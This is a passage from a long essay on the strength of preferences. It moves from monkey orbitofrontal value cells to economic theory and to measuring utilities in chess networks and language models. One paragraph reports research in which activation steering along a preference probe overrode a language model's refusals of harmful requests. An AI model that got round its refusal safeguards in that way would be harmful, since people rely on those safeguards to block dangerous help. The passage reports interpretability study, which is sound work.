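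Uncorrected range adaptation would distort choices. Suppose grape juice has values from 0 to 2 in a session, and apple juice, which comes in larger amounts, has values from 0 to 10. The best offer of each would produce the same firing rate, and a circuit that compared raw rates would treat the two as equally good. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range doesn't change monkeys' preferences, and infers that the decision circuit corrects for the adaptation.

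A monkey's brain therefore seems to rescale its signals without changing the monkey's choices, as the engineer's machine did in a thought experiment. But full adaptation takes at least ten to twenty trials.

The rescaling may not be complete. *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex* (Conen and Padoa-Schioppa, 2019) reports that the cells adapt only partly. Firing rates may therefore retain some information about how the values in one session compare with those in another, but interpreting it requires knowing how far the cell has adapted. *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation* reports evidence of range adaptation in humans too, from brain scans of people choosing between a fixed payment now and various later payments.

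### Stimulating the value cells

A correlation between cells' firing and value doesn't show that the cells help cause choices, as the vending machine's unused price list illustrated. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, tested whether they do by passing small electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex of three rhesus monkeys. The researchers couldn't raise the value of one juice alone, because the cells for different juices are mixed together and a current affects them all.

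Range adaptation let them avoid this problem. Suppose a current adds one spike per second to every cell like the one in the table. That is a tenth of the firing range, so it should act like raising a juice's value by a tenth of that juice's value range. For a juice with values from 0 to 10 the rise is 1, and for a juice with values from 0 to 2 it is 0.2. The current should therefore push choices towards the juice with the wider range.

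Ballesta and colleagues tested this prediction in two of the monkeys over 97 sessions of about 500 trials each. In roughly half of the trials, they applied a current of 50 microamps for one second while both offers were on the screen. Choices tended to shift towards the juice with the wider range, as predicted. Across sessions, the correlation between the shift and the difference in ranges was at least 0.34. A correlation of 0.34 would mean that the ranges account for only a little over a tenth of the variation in the shift, though some of the rest may come from the current working better on some days than others. In 33 cases, the researchers ran two sessions in a row with the same juices and the electrode left in place, changing only the amounts on offer. The shift still tended to follow the ranges.

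The current also made the monkeys choose faster, as they normally did when the juice they chose was worth more to them. The same current thus affected both what they chose and how quickly they chose it, as we would expect if the cells held a quantity that functions as strength of preference. The simplest drift-diffusion model does not explain the faster choices, because in that model speed depends on the difference between the two values, and adding the same amount to both leaves the difference unchanged.

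Stronger currents, of at least 100 microamps, disrupted the choices of two monkeys that saw the offers one after the other. A current during the first offer pushed them towards the second. A current during the second offer pushed them towards the first and also made their choices more erratic. Ballesta and colleagues think the current interfered with the valuation of whichever juice was on the screen and, during the second offer, with the comparison between the two juices as well.

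A later study, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, reports that weak stimulation can disrupt the comparison without altering the values of the offers. A weak current can therefore affect different stages of the decision in different experiments, so it is much less precise than overwriting a number in a register.

### Disputes about what the cells do

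The evidence from rodents is mixed. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) switched off the medial orbitofrontal cortex in rats, and the rats' choices between goods did not change. They had earlier switched off the lateral part, with the same result. The medial inactivation did disrupt another task that depends on this area, so it had evidently worked. But in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) found that rats needed a nearby part of the orbitofrontal cortex to make economic decisions. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) found that switching off the lateral orbital area made the relative values of juices change erratically. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this disagreement.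 Some animals may also be able to choose consistently without the orbitofrontal cortex, in which case their choices would not depend only on the numbers in it.

Researchers also dispute what the firing represents. *Lateral orbitofrontal neurons acquire responses to upshifted, downshifted, or blocked cues* argues that activity resembling a value signal might instead represent the particular outcome the animal expects, from which it works out a value. Reading that activity as value would then be like mistaking the belief for the preference in an evaluator that multiplies the two to get a score.

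One way to investigate this is to feed an animal one food until it wants no more. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a review of theories about the region, describes experiments in which orbitofrontal cells responded less to an odour after the animal had drunk its fill of the juice paired with it. A 2025 review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, interprets such results as showing that the region represents how rewarding something is. The odour hasn't changed, so the cells can't be responding to it alone. But their activity might represent an expected outcome that has become less appealing, so the result doesn't refute the rival theory. If the firing does represent value, the strength of the monkey's preference for grape juice can change during a meal.

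### Comparing people by how they learn

In *Utility Comparisons Naturalized*, a master's thesis in philosophy at the University of Manitoba, Vlaovic (2006) looks to neuroscience for a way to compare different people's preferences. He argues that facts about what neuroscientists call learning could make it true that one person's utility is lower than another's. He mentions only in passing the question of whether anyone could discover those facts in practice.

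Vlaovic argues mainly against the economist John Harsanyi, who thought that we compare people by imagining ourselves in their place, with their tastes and upbringing. Harsanyi assumed that once we allow for differences in taste and upbringing, people's basic psychological reactions are much the same. Vlaovic finds this assumption implausible as Harsanyi states it, and adds that he can't remember ever comparing people in this way. He thinks a better account has to start from how human psychology works.

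For this he relies on a theory of desire by the philosopher Tim Schroeder, who supervised the thesis. On Schroeder's theory, to desire something is to treat it as a reward, meaning that representing it as having happened helps drive a certain kind of learning in the brain. If the strength of a desire depends on how much learning it drives, two people's desires share a physical quantity that someone could in principle compare.

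The vending machine shows why the comparison would still be difficult. One good cup of cocoa raised its estimate by 0.035, but a machine that stored every value at a hundred times the size would have raised its estimate by 3.5 without wanting cocoa more strongly. We could avoid this problem of scale by measuring how much the machine's later choices change. But a machine with twice the learning rate would change about twice as much after the same cup, and it seems wrong to say that a faster learner has stronger desires. Expectations are another problem, because someone who gets exactly the tea she expected may learn nothing from it, however much she wanted it.

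Vlaovic could reply that human reward systems are similar enough for the same signal to mean much the same thing in different people. This would be another similarity assumption, but about brains rather than psychological reactions, and neuroscientists could at least test parts of it. Range adaptation gives some reason to doubt it, since the same firing rate can represent different values even within one monkey.

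The thesis also assumes that mental states are more than dispositions to behave, so anyone who believes that only choices determine preferences will reject its argument.

### The case for mindless economics

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) that brain data is irrelevant to economic models. On their view, these models predict choices and don't describe the brain, so no discovery about the brain can refute them. A model that gives cocoa a utility of 0.65 predicts the outputs of the evaluator and the lookup table equally well. If the engineer opens the machine and finds no such number, the model's predictions are still just as good.

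Ballesta and colleagues, neuroscientists who study value, trace the idea that people choose by computing and comparing values to Daniel Bernoulli, Adam Smith and Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. The idea concerns what happens inside the chooser, and they argue that behaviour alone can't prove it. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices under sequential offers* describes the results from recording and stimulation as "a long-sought validation for the construct of value". On this view, the brain data support the hypothesis, even if a modern economist can predict choices without it.

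Another reply is that knowing about the brain can improve the predictions themselves, as Colin Camerer argued in *The Case for Mindful Economics* (2008). For instance, a brain scan showing orbitofrontal damage would be a reason to expect more circular preferences. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept this and still say that the circular choices conflict with the model and the damage does not.

Their argument holds for models whose only purpose is to predict choices. But it doesn't show that preferences have no strength beyond what choices reveal, just as the success of Hicks's theory of demand didn't show that people have only rankings. Even if an economist leaves the orbitofrontal cortex out of a model of a monkey's choices, cells there still carry a quantity that rises with the amount of juice. When Ballesta and colleagues changed that quantity, they altered what the monkeys chose.

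## What has been read from trained neural networks

Trained neural networks are the closest thing to a fully known chooser that anyone has built. A network consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and fixed rules of arithmetic that turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights can print them all, run the network on any input, record every intermediate number, and change any of those numbers during the run. Neuroscientists can do little of this with a monkey's brain. But the weights are unlabeled, because training sets them through many small adjustments and no programmer decides where to store a value for tea.

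A network that holds conversations can't be a lookup table, because the table would need as many rows as Block's machine, so the network has to calculate its replies. Calculating doesn't make it an evaluator, since a calculation can lead to a choice without producing a number for how good each option is.

### Networks that play chess and Sokoban

Chess programs traditionally choose a move by searching through possible continuations and comparing where they lead. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well a network could play without searching. They used Stockfish, a conventional search program, to produce about 15 billion scores for the legal moves in positions from ten million human games. They trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the score from the position and the move. To play, the system scores every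 legal move and picks the one with the highest score. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster standard.

The network can't simply have memorised the scores, because at 32 bits per weight it holds 8.6 billion bits, which is less than 0.6 of a bit for each score.

The whole system is an evaluator, and its value variable, an estimate of the chance of winning, is easy to find because the researchers made it the output. If three moves score 60, 58 and 30 per cent, the gap between the second and third is 14 times the gap between the first and second. However, an estimated chance of winning looks more like a belief than a preference. The nearest thing to a preference is the instruction to pick the highest score, and reversing it would make the system play to lose, with no change to the network. The scores also don't measure how quickly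 a move wins. When several moves all led to near-certain wins, the system could switch between them without finishing the game, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose.

They trained another version to predict Stockfish's move directly. It outputs a probability for each move but no estimate of the chance of winning. A network without that estimate in its output could therefore play much the same chess as one with it, and might still compute something similar internally. Erik Jenner and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), studied a network from the program Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves without running a search. From its internal activity, they could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy in the positions they selected. A network may therefore do something like search internally even when the program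 around it does not.

Planning is clearer in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues examined a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no search program. They used probes, simple models trained to predict some quantity from a network's internal activity. From the activity at each square, the probes predicted which way the agent would later push a box off it. The probes showed routes forming before the agent carried them out, and changing as the network kept computing. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a different route, the agent tended to follow it, even if it was longer.

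The plan helps cause the moves, but it represents where boxes will go, and the probes did not measure how good a route was. Agents trained in this way usually have a second output that estimates the reward still to come. The training procedure uses that estimate to adjust the weights, but the program does not use it when picking a move.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), by Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues, traces part of the mechanism in a similar network. High activity at a square represents a planned push, and negative activity spreads back from obstacles and erases the last steps of a failing route. The level of activity might be a score for the route, or it might show only how settled the plan is.

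### Turning a language model's choices into numbers

Developers train large language models first to continue text and then to act as assistants. Unlike chess and Sokoban networks, which have few things to choose between, these models will answer when asked to choose between almost any two things. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this to look for utility functions in 23 language models, 18 of them with openly available weights.

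Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike. Each question gave the model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about roughly 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, favouring pairs whose estimated utilities were close and outcomes they had asked about less often. They asked about each chosen pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

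To turn these percentages into utilities, they used a random utility model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next. In their version, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, the utility of outcome *x* follows a bell curve with mean μ(*x*) and standard deviation σ(*x*). The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P* = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²) )

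where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. A computer then searches for the means and standard deviations that best reproduce the observed percentages.

Suppose a language model picks tea over cocoa 80 per cent of the time. Eighty per cent of a standard bell curve lies below 0.84, so the gap between the two means must be 0.84 times the combined noise. If both drinks have a standard deviation of 1, the combined noise is √2 and the gap is 1.19. Multiplying the gap and the noise by the same number does not change the percentages, as in the drift-diffusion model, so the 1.19 is in units of the assumed standard deviation.

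Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities they fitted for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0 per cent of the pairs held back from the fitting. The same procedure applied to random answers scored 50.3 per cent. More capable models generally gave a better fit. From these and other results, they concluded that language models develop coherent value systems as they get larger, and that developers should examine and correct those systems directly.

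The 92 per cent figure measures only the accuracy of the ranking. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if it named the option the model chose more often, whatever the margin. Cubing every fitted mean would not change their order, so the score would be the same.

### Probes and interventions

Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes to predict the mean and standard deviation of each outcome's utility from the model's internal activity as it processed the outcome's description. The probe's predictions of choices were close to chance in the smallest of three Llama models, with one billion weights, but in the largest, with 70 billion, they were nearly as accurate as predictions from utilities fitted directly to the choices. The researchers took this as evidence that large models represent utilities internally, and compared it with Stauffer and colleagues' work on monkeys.

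A successful probe shows that the model's activity contains enough information to work out the utility, but the model may not use that information to choose. The probe might also be detecting the topic of the text. If a model prefers fiction to mathematics, the topic alone will predict many of its choices.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, addressed both problems. They had two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to carry out. They fitted utilities to these choices as Mazeika and colleagues had, then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When they tested on a topic left out of training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. A probe trained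 on a separate network that encodes only the content of text predicted both models' utilities less accurately.

They then kept the task the same and changed what the model would prefer. Telling the model that it adored cheese raised the probe's scores for tasks about cheese, in line with the change in the model's choices. When Gemma had no special instructions, its probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones on the same topics. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful tasks 1.15 points above the harmless ones. The text-only probe moved in the same direction but still scored the harmful tasks lower. These results make it harder to explain the original probe as a detector of harmful subject matter.

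The most direct evidence comes from steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a network's activity while it runs. Gilg and colleagues added the probe's pattern to Gemma's activity on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. The pattern was at most 6 per cent of the activity's average size. Across that range, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. Random patterns of the same size had no effect.

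This resembles the engineer's test of overwriting cocoa's number and seeing the machine switch drinks. But the same method produced no comparable change in Qwen, even though Qwen's probe made better predictions. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's design, which sends different inputs through different parts of the network, may interfere with this kind of steering. Qwen's activity might still contain a value variable, but the evidence for one is only correlational.

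Even in Gemma, the number that predicts preferences may not cause them. The probe generalised best when reading activity at the network's 32nd layer, but steering worked best at the 23rd. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the pattern that best detected the concept was not the one that best changed it. Gilg and colleagues also found several unrelated patterns of activity that tracked preferences, and they don't claim that theirs is the only one. An engineer in their position has found several candidate registers and shown that writing to one changes the choice.

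Steering with the pattern could also override Gemma's refusals of harmful requests. That would make sense if the pattern represented how appealing a task is, but a pattern for general willingness to comply could have the same effect. Gilg and colleagues found that steering can make the model choose tasks that go against its assigned character. This is evidence that the pattern tracks more than obedience to the character prompt, but it doesn't rule out a general willingness to comply.

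### Whether preferred outcomes produce more effort

If the fitted utilities measure strength of preference, they should affect a model's effort as well as its choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this on seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus.

The researchers first fitted each model's utilities for outcomes such as saving lives in particular countries or adopting particular policies. Then they asked the model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. They told it that a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if its work won. Each prompt had two versions, one with an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece of work was better without seeing the outcome.

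Work written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models could have done better, because work written after an added plea to try hard won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, and the plea improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations.

The result counts against treating the fitted utilities as strengths of preference in the fuller sense, where one quantity governs choice, effort and learning. It is weaker evidence that the models have no such strengths, because a model might work equally well for sponsors it prefers and sponsors it doesn't, as a conscientious translator does for clients she likes and clients she merely tolerates. The models may also treat an imaginary sponsor as part of the exercise. Outcomes did sometimes matter. Work for plainly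 harmful causes won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against work with no stated cause. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the lower rate may reflect a learned reluctance rather than a general link between utility and effort.

Mazeika and colleagues found a closer link between utilities and free-form choices. They asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. Naming a painting is still a choice, so this doesn't test whether the utilities affect anything besides choices.

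### Rankings

The evidence is strongest for rankings. Zhou and Ackerman's fitted utilities correctly predicted between 88.9 and 100 per cent of held-out choices, depending on the model and the kind of outcome. Mazeika and colleagues report that fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle in the largest models they tested. Their rankings for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little when they translated or reworded the questions, added typing errors or renamed the options.

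Other researchers have found less stability. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, which found that measures of models' cultural values changed with the format and phrasing of the questions. It also cites earlier work in which swapping the order of the answers made responses less consistent.

Mazeika and colleagues saw order effects too. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow a tie. Averaging over both orders counts a model that answers "A" each time as evenly split, and it made the fitted utilities more accurate. That supports their interpretation for outcomes the model values about equally, though it doesn't show that every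 order effect is harmless.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that language models' choices remain somewhat inconsistent however the question is asked. They asked seven open-weight models which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. Many random utility models imply that if a chooser picks tea over cocoa 80 per cent of the time and cocoa over coffee 70 per cent of the time, it must pick tea over coffee at least 80 per cent of the time. The language models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and the order of options fixed.

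The rule holds only if the noise is the same for every option. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own standard deviation, so their model can break the rule. Their model can't produce a circle of majority choices, because the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues reported such a circle in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

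One proposed explanation for a language model's inconsistent choices is that it contains several consistent rankings and switches between them from one answer to the next, much as a committee of consistent voters can produce inconsistent majorities. A mixture of rankings often predicted choices better than a single one. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough to describe its choices in the car dilemmas, but the jokes required the equivalent of about three.

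Some models also seemed to need several rankings for city populations, where there is a single right answer. OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of nearly five. Those rankings can't represent different values, so they may reflect different ways of guessing, and the same might be true of some of the rankings for jokes. Chawla and colleagues say they are describing behaviour and make no claim about mechanism.

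A model's ranking also depends on the character it is playing. Gilg and colleagues found a correlation of −0.146 between the utilities of Gemma's evil character and those of its usual assistant. The weights are the same for both characters, so they determine how the ranking varies with the prompt, and the network may have no further ranking of its own.

### Gap ratios

Gap ratios can be calculated from the fitted utilities, but they depend on assumptions about noise that the choices barely test. The Thurstone model assumes that noise follows a bell curve. Chawla and colleagues' model builds on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap is the logarithm of the odds, as in the earlier example with exponential noise. The table applies both models to the same invented percentages, with a standard deviation of 1 for each drink in the Thurstone model.

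| | How often the model chooses it | Gap under Thurstone | Gap under Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea over cocoa | 80% | 1.19 | 1.39 |
| Cocoa over coffee | 93% | 2.09 | 2.59 |
| Ratio of the second gap to the first | | 1.75 | 1.87 |

Thurstone's model predicts that tea will be chosen over coffee 99.0 per cent of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts 98.2 per cent. Twenty answers are too few to show which model is right, but answers on thousands of pairs, taken together, might be enough.

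Large gaps are especially hard to measure directly. If a model gives the same answer all 20 times, its true rate could be 90 per cent or 99.99 per cent. Estimating a large gap therefore requires adding up smaller gaps between intermediate outcomes, and asking mostly about close pairs helps with this. The sum is valid only if one utility function governs all the gaps. If the model instead switches between rankings, a 70 per cent preference for tea might mean that it always picks tea under one ranking and cocoa under another, and the percentage would measure how often the model uses each ranking.

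Averaging over the order of the options can also distort gaps. Suppose the true gap in log odds is 0.5 for one pair and 4 for another, a ratio of 8, and the model also has a bias of 2 towards whatever is labelled "A". For the first pair, it picks the better option 92.4 per cent of the time when that option is "A" and 18.2 per cent when it is "B". The average is 55.3 per cent, which implies a gap of 0.21. The same calculation for the second pair gives 2.74. The ranking stays the same, but the ratio grows from 8 to nearly 13. Averaging the log odds instead of the percentages would recover the true gaps in this example.

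Lotteries offer an independent check because they measure gaps in utility without relying on how often a model's choices vary. Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries among the outcomes and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes. The two figures were closer in more capable models. The same was true when the probabilities were only implied, as in a comparison between a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election and particular candidates winning it.

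This is the best evidence so far that the gaps are more than a product of the noise assumption, because the averages should not match if the fitting had enlarged some gaps and shrunk others. But the match is approximate, and language models have processed a lot of text about expected value, so they might average the prizes because they learned that this is the correct way to assess a gamble.

The best-known numbers in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates, such as Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To calculate these rates, they fitted a curve of the form *a* ln(*N*) + *b* to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country, then found the numbers of lives at which two curves had equal utility. For example, if one Japanese life has a utility of 0 and the American curve is 0.5 ln(*N*) − 1.15, the utilities are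 equal at about *N* = 10. This ratio is a point of indifference, like a monkey's trade of three units of apple juice for one of grape, and not a measure of how strong a preference is. Cubing every utility would leave the crossover at ten lives but change the ratios between utility gaps.

Asking language models directly for the strength of preferences hasn't produced consistent answers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements, such as how much a described person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel. No single utility function came close to reproducing the answers. The judgements concerned someone else's preferences, so they bear only indirectly on the models' own.

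Probes also can't yet settle whether physical knowledge of a network reveals how strong its preferences are. Gilg and colleagues' correlations of 0.87 and 0.94 depend on the sizes of the gaps between utilities, unlike Mazeika and colleagues' 92 per cent. But Gilg and colleagues trained the probe to predict utilities that relied on the Thurstone assumption, so the probe would reproduce any distortion in them.

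### A shared unit

No one has found a shared unit by inspecting these networks. The closest hint of one is Mazeika and colleagues' finding that the utilities of more capable models are more alike. They measured this mainly by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths. Two models could therefore match perfectly on this measure even if one had much stronger preferences than the other.

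The noise can't serve as the unit either. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they pick each word. If a model answers "tea" 80 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, then at 0.5 the log odds double and it answers "tea" 94 per cent of the time. A Bradley–Terry fit would then give a gap twice as large, although the weights and everything the network computed before the final random draw are the same. Mazeika and colleagues report that their fitted means had correlations above 0.99 across temperatures, but doubling every mean at one temperature wouldn't change the correlation.

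Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge another obstacle to comparing models. Each description is news about the world, and how good the news is depends on what the model already assumes. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to learning that it has been. They suggest giving every model the same starting assumptions. Differences in utility would then concern the same changes in the world for every model, but each model's utilities would still have their own scale.

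## Whether two systems' preferences can be put on one scale

Suppose an engineer looks after two vending machines, one in a café and one in a railway station, that share a spare tank. She can fill the tank with tea or with cocoa. The café machine prefers tea and the station machine prefers cocoa, so she wants to know which preference is stronger. Both machines are evaluators, and she has established the gap ratios within each. Their registers hold these numbers:

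| | Water | Soup | Coffee | Cocoa | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café machine | 0 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Station machine | 1 | 0 | 19 | 20 | 9 |

The café machine scores tea 5 points above cocoa, and the station machine scores cocoa 11 points above tea. Rescaling either machine's scores can change its gap without changing any of its choices, so the larger gap doesn't show that the station machine's preference is stronger. To compare the strengths of the two preferences, the engineer needs a unit shared by both machines.

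Anyone who tries to combine several people's preferences has the same problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet four modest conditions. The method must work for any set of individual rankings, and it must put one option above another whenever everyone does. How it ranks two options must depend only on how people rate those two. No single person's preferences may always decide the result. Christian List explains in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (2002) that the difficulty remains even if we know the ratios between the gaps in each person's preferences. It goes away if people's utilities share a unit or a zero, or if we can compare how high two people's utilities are.

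### Best at 1, worst at 0

In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that the usual economic view of utility permits only one rule for comparing people's utility. Grilo (2026), which has the same title, presents a summary of Hausman's paper written by a language model. Hausman said he thought the summary was accurate.

Hausman argues against the theory that people are well off to the extent that the world is as they prefer it to be, whatever they feel about it. On this theory, whether Jill is better off than Ira depends only on whose preferences are better satisfied. Hausman takes literally the economists' claim that utility just represents preference, so on his reading a utility number shows only how high someone ranks an option.

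If we know only the two rankings, we can say whether each person is at the top, at the bottom or somewhere in between. Counting the options above and below someone's position doesn't make this more precise, because the count depends on how finely we divide the options. If we include lotteries, there are infinitely many options on either side of any position in the middle. Knowing the gap ratios doesn't help either if the scale has no top or bottom, because the distance in both directions is then infinite for everyone. But Hausman thinks that if each person has a best and a worst option, we must use the zero-one rule, which sets the best at 1 and the worst at 0.

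Other defenders of the rule had presented it as a way of treating people fairly, but Hausman's argument doesn't rely on fairness. If Jill and Ira are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preference satisfied to any degree, so neither can have more preference satisfaction than the other. Hausman also imagines that Jill's preferences shift until they are identical to Ira's, while she remains at the bottom and is no better or worse off than before. She and Ira would then have the same preferences and be in the same position, so they must be equally well off. If she had been worse off than Ira before the shift, her welfare would have had to rise to match his, but by assumption it stayed the same.

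Under the zero-one rule, the café machine's gap is 5/10 = 0.50 and the station machine's is 11/20 = 0.55, so the engineer should narrowly favour cocoa.

Arrow had suggested another way to compare people, by asking whether one would rather be Ira in his situation or Jill in hers. Hausman replies that nobody's answer could settle who is better off. Someone might prefer to be Jill because she is noble, which is different from being better off. Or they might prefer it because they think she is better off, but then they have already made the comparison that their preference was supposed to explain.

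### What the zero-one rule implies

Hausman applies the rule to everything a person has conceived of, including things they will never get, so the result depends on imagination. Suppose the café machine's manufacturer adds a register for champagne, which nobody will ever stock, and sets it at 40. The machine's range grows from 10 to 40, and its gap between tea and cocoa shrinks from 0.50 to 0.125. The rule likewise rates people who are good at imagining bliss as worse off than people who aren't. It also violates Arrow's condition that a choice between two options should depend only on how people rate those two.

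Other critics thought the rule was unfair or false. Peter Hammond objected that giving everyone 90 per cent of their maximum satisfaction would give greedy people far more than undemanding ones. John Rawls complained that the rule would let us make people better off by teaching them simple desires. James Griffin denied that everyone's satisfaction peaks at the same level. Amartya Sen noted that one could instead make each person's utilities add up to 1. With the worst drink at 0, this gives gaps of 5/25 = 0.20 for the café machine and 11/49 = 0.22 for the station machine.

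Hausman answers that Sen's alternative doesn't measure how far anyone's preferences are satisfied, and that Griffin's peaks concern something other than preference satisfaction. He agrees that the zero-one rule's results seem wrong, but he blames the theory that welfare is preference satisfaction. If that theory commits us to the rule, and the rule gives unacceptable answers, then welfare must be something else. Sevilla gives an example that supports this conclusion. John is depressed even when he has the option he would choose over all others, while another man is happy with his own top choice. Under the zero-one rule, they are equally well off because each has what he most prefers.

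Grilo objects that the rule makes a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best as good as a human's. David Mathers replies that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally. But he accepts that the rule, combined with strict preference utilitarianism, probably does give humans and animals equal weight, and he suspects that utilitarianism might be at fault. The objection is even stronger for machines. The rule would treat a vending machine's preference between two drinks as exactly as strong as a person's preference for their best imaginable life over their worst.

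Weintraub (1996) replies to Hausman in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, arguing that his case for the zero-one rule fails. She also disputes his premise that a theory of welfare is untenable if it doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons. If that premise is correct, she argues, it can also be used against other plausible theories of the good. The theory that welfare is pleasure is a likely example, because comparing one person's pleasure with another's may be no easier than comparing their preferences.

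One can resist Hausman's argument for the rule by distinguishing proportions from amounts. A full pint glass and a full half-pint glass are equally full, but the pint holds more beer. Hausman would say that a ranking has nothing like volume, so we can compare only how high an option stands in each ranking. That is a good answer if utility records only an option's position in a ranking. But it doesn't rule out that the strength of a preference is a quantity in a mechanism that affects effort and hesitation. That quantity could be larger in one machine than in another even when both have the drink they rank highest.

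### Equal variance

The zero-one rule uses only the two ends of a scale, so one extreme option can shrink the gaps between all the others. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend a rule that takes every option into account by rescaling each chooser's utilities to have the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean). They argue that this is the best way to give every chooser an equal say, and they also apply it to someone who has to weigh moral theories against one another while unsure which is true.

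The café machine's numbers have a mean of 5. Their squared distances from it are 25, 1, 1, 0 and 25, which average 10.4, so the standard deviation is √10.4 = 3.22. Dividing the numbers by 3.22 gives them a variance of 1 and makes the gap between tea and cocoa 5/3.22 = 1.55. The station machine's numbers lie mostly near the two ends of its range, so their standard deviation is larger, at 8.52, and its gap becomes 11/8.52 = 1.29. Tea therefore wins under equal variance, although cocoa won under the zero-one rule.

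However, the result depends on how we list the options. Suppose the menu lists tea four times, once for each colour of cup, and neither machine cares about the colour. The gaps become 1.42 for the café machine and 1.63 for the station machine, and the engineer should now fill the tank with cocoa. A defender can avoid this by counting options as one if every chooser treats them alike. But if the café machine ranked the four colours, each a thousandth of a unit above the next, the teas would count separately again and the answer would switch from tea to cocoa. Giving each option a weight would make the rule less abrupt, but then someone has to choose the weights. Adding champagne to the café machine's original list at 40 also still reduces the gap, from 1.55 to 0.37.

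Giving everyone an equal say is a reasonable aim when people vote or share resources, but it doesn't show how much anyone cares. A rule that gives everyone the same total influence does so even if some of them are nearly indifferent to every outcome.

### Fixing two options in advance

We could also choose two options and assume that moving from one to the other benefits everyone equally. List suggests two bundles of goods, one that leaves a person deprived and another that gives them as much as they could use. If two people satisfy the conditions for measuring utility with lotteries, this assumption gives them a shared unit. List acknowledges that the assumption is normative and doesn't come from the evidence.

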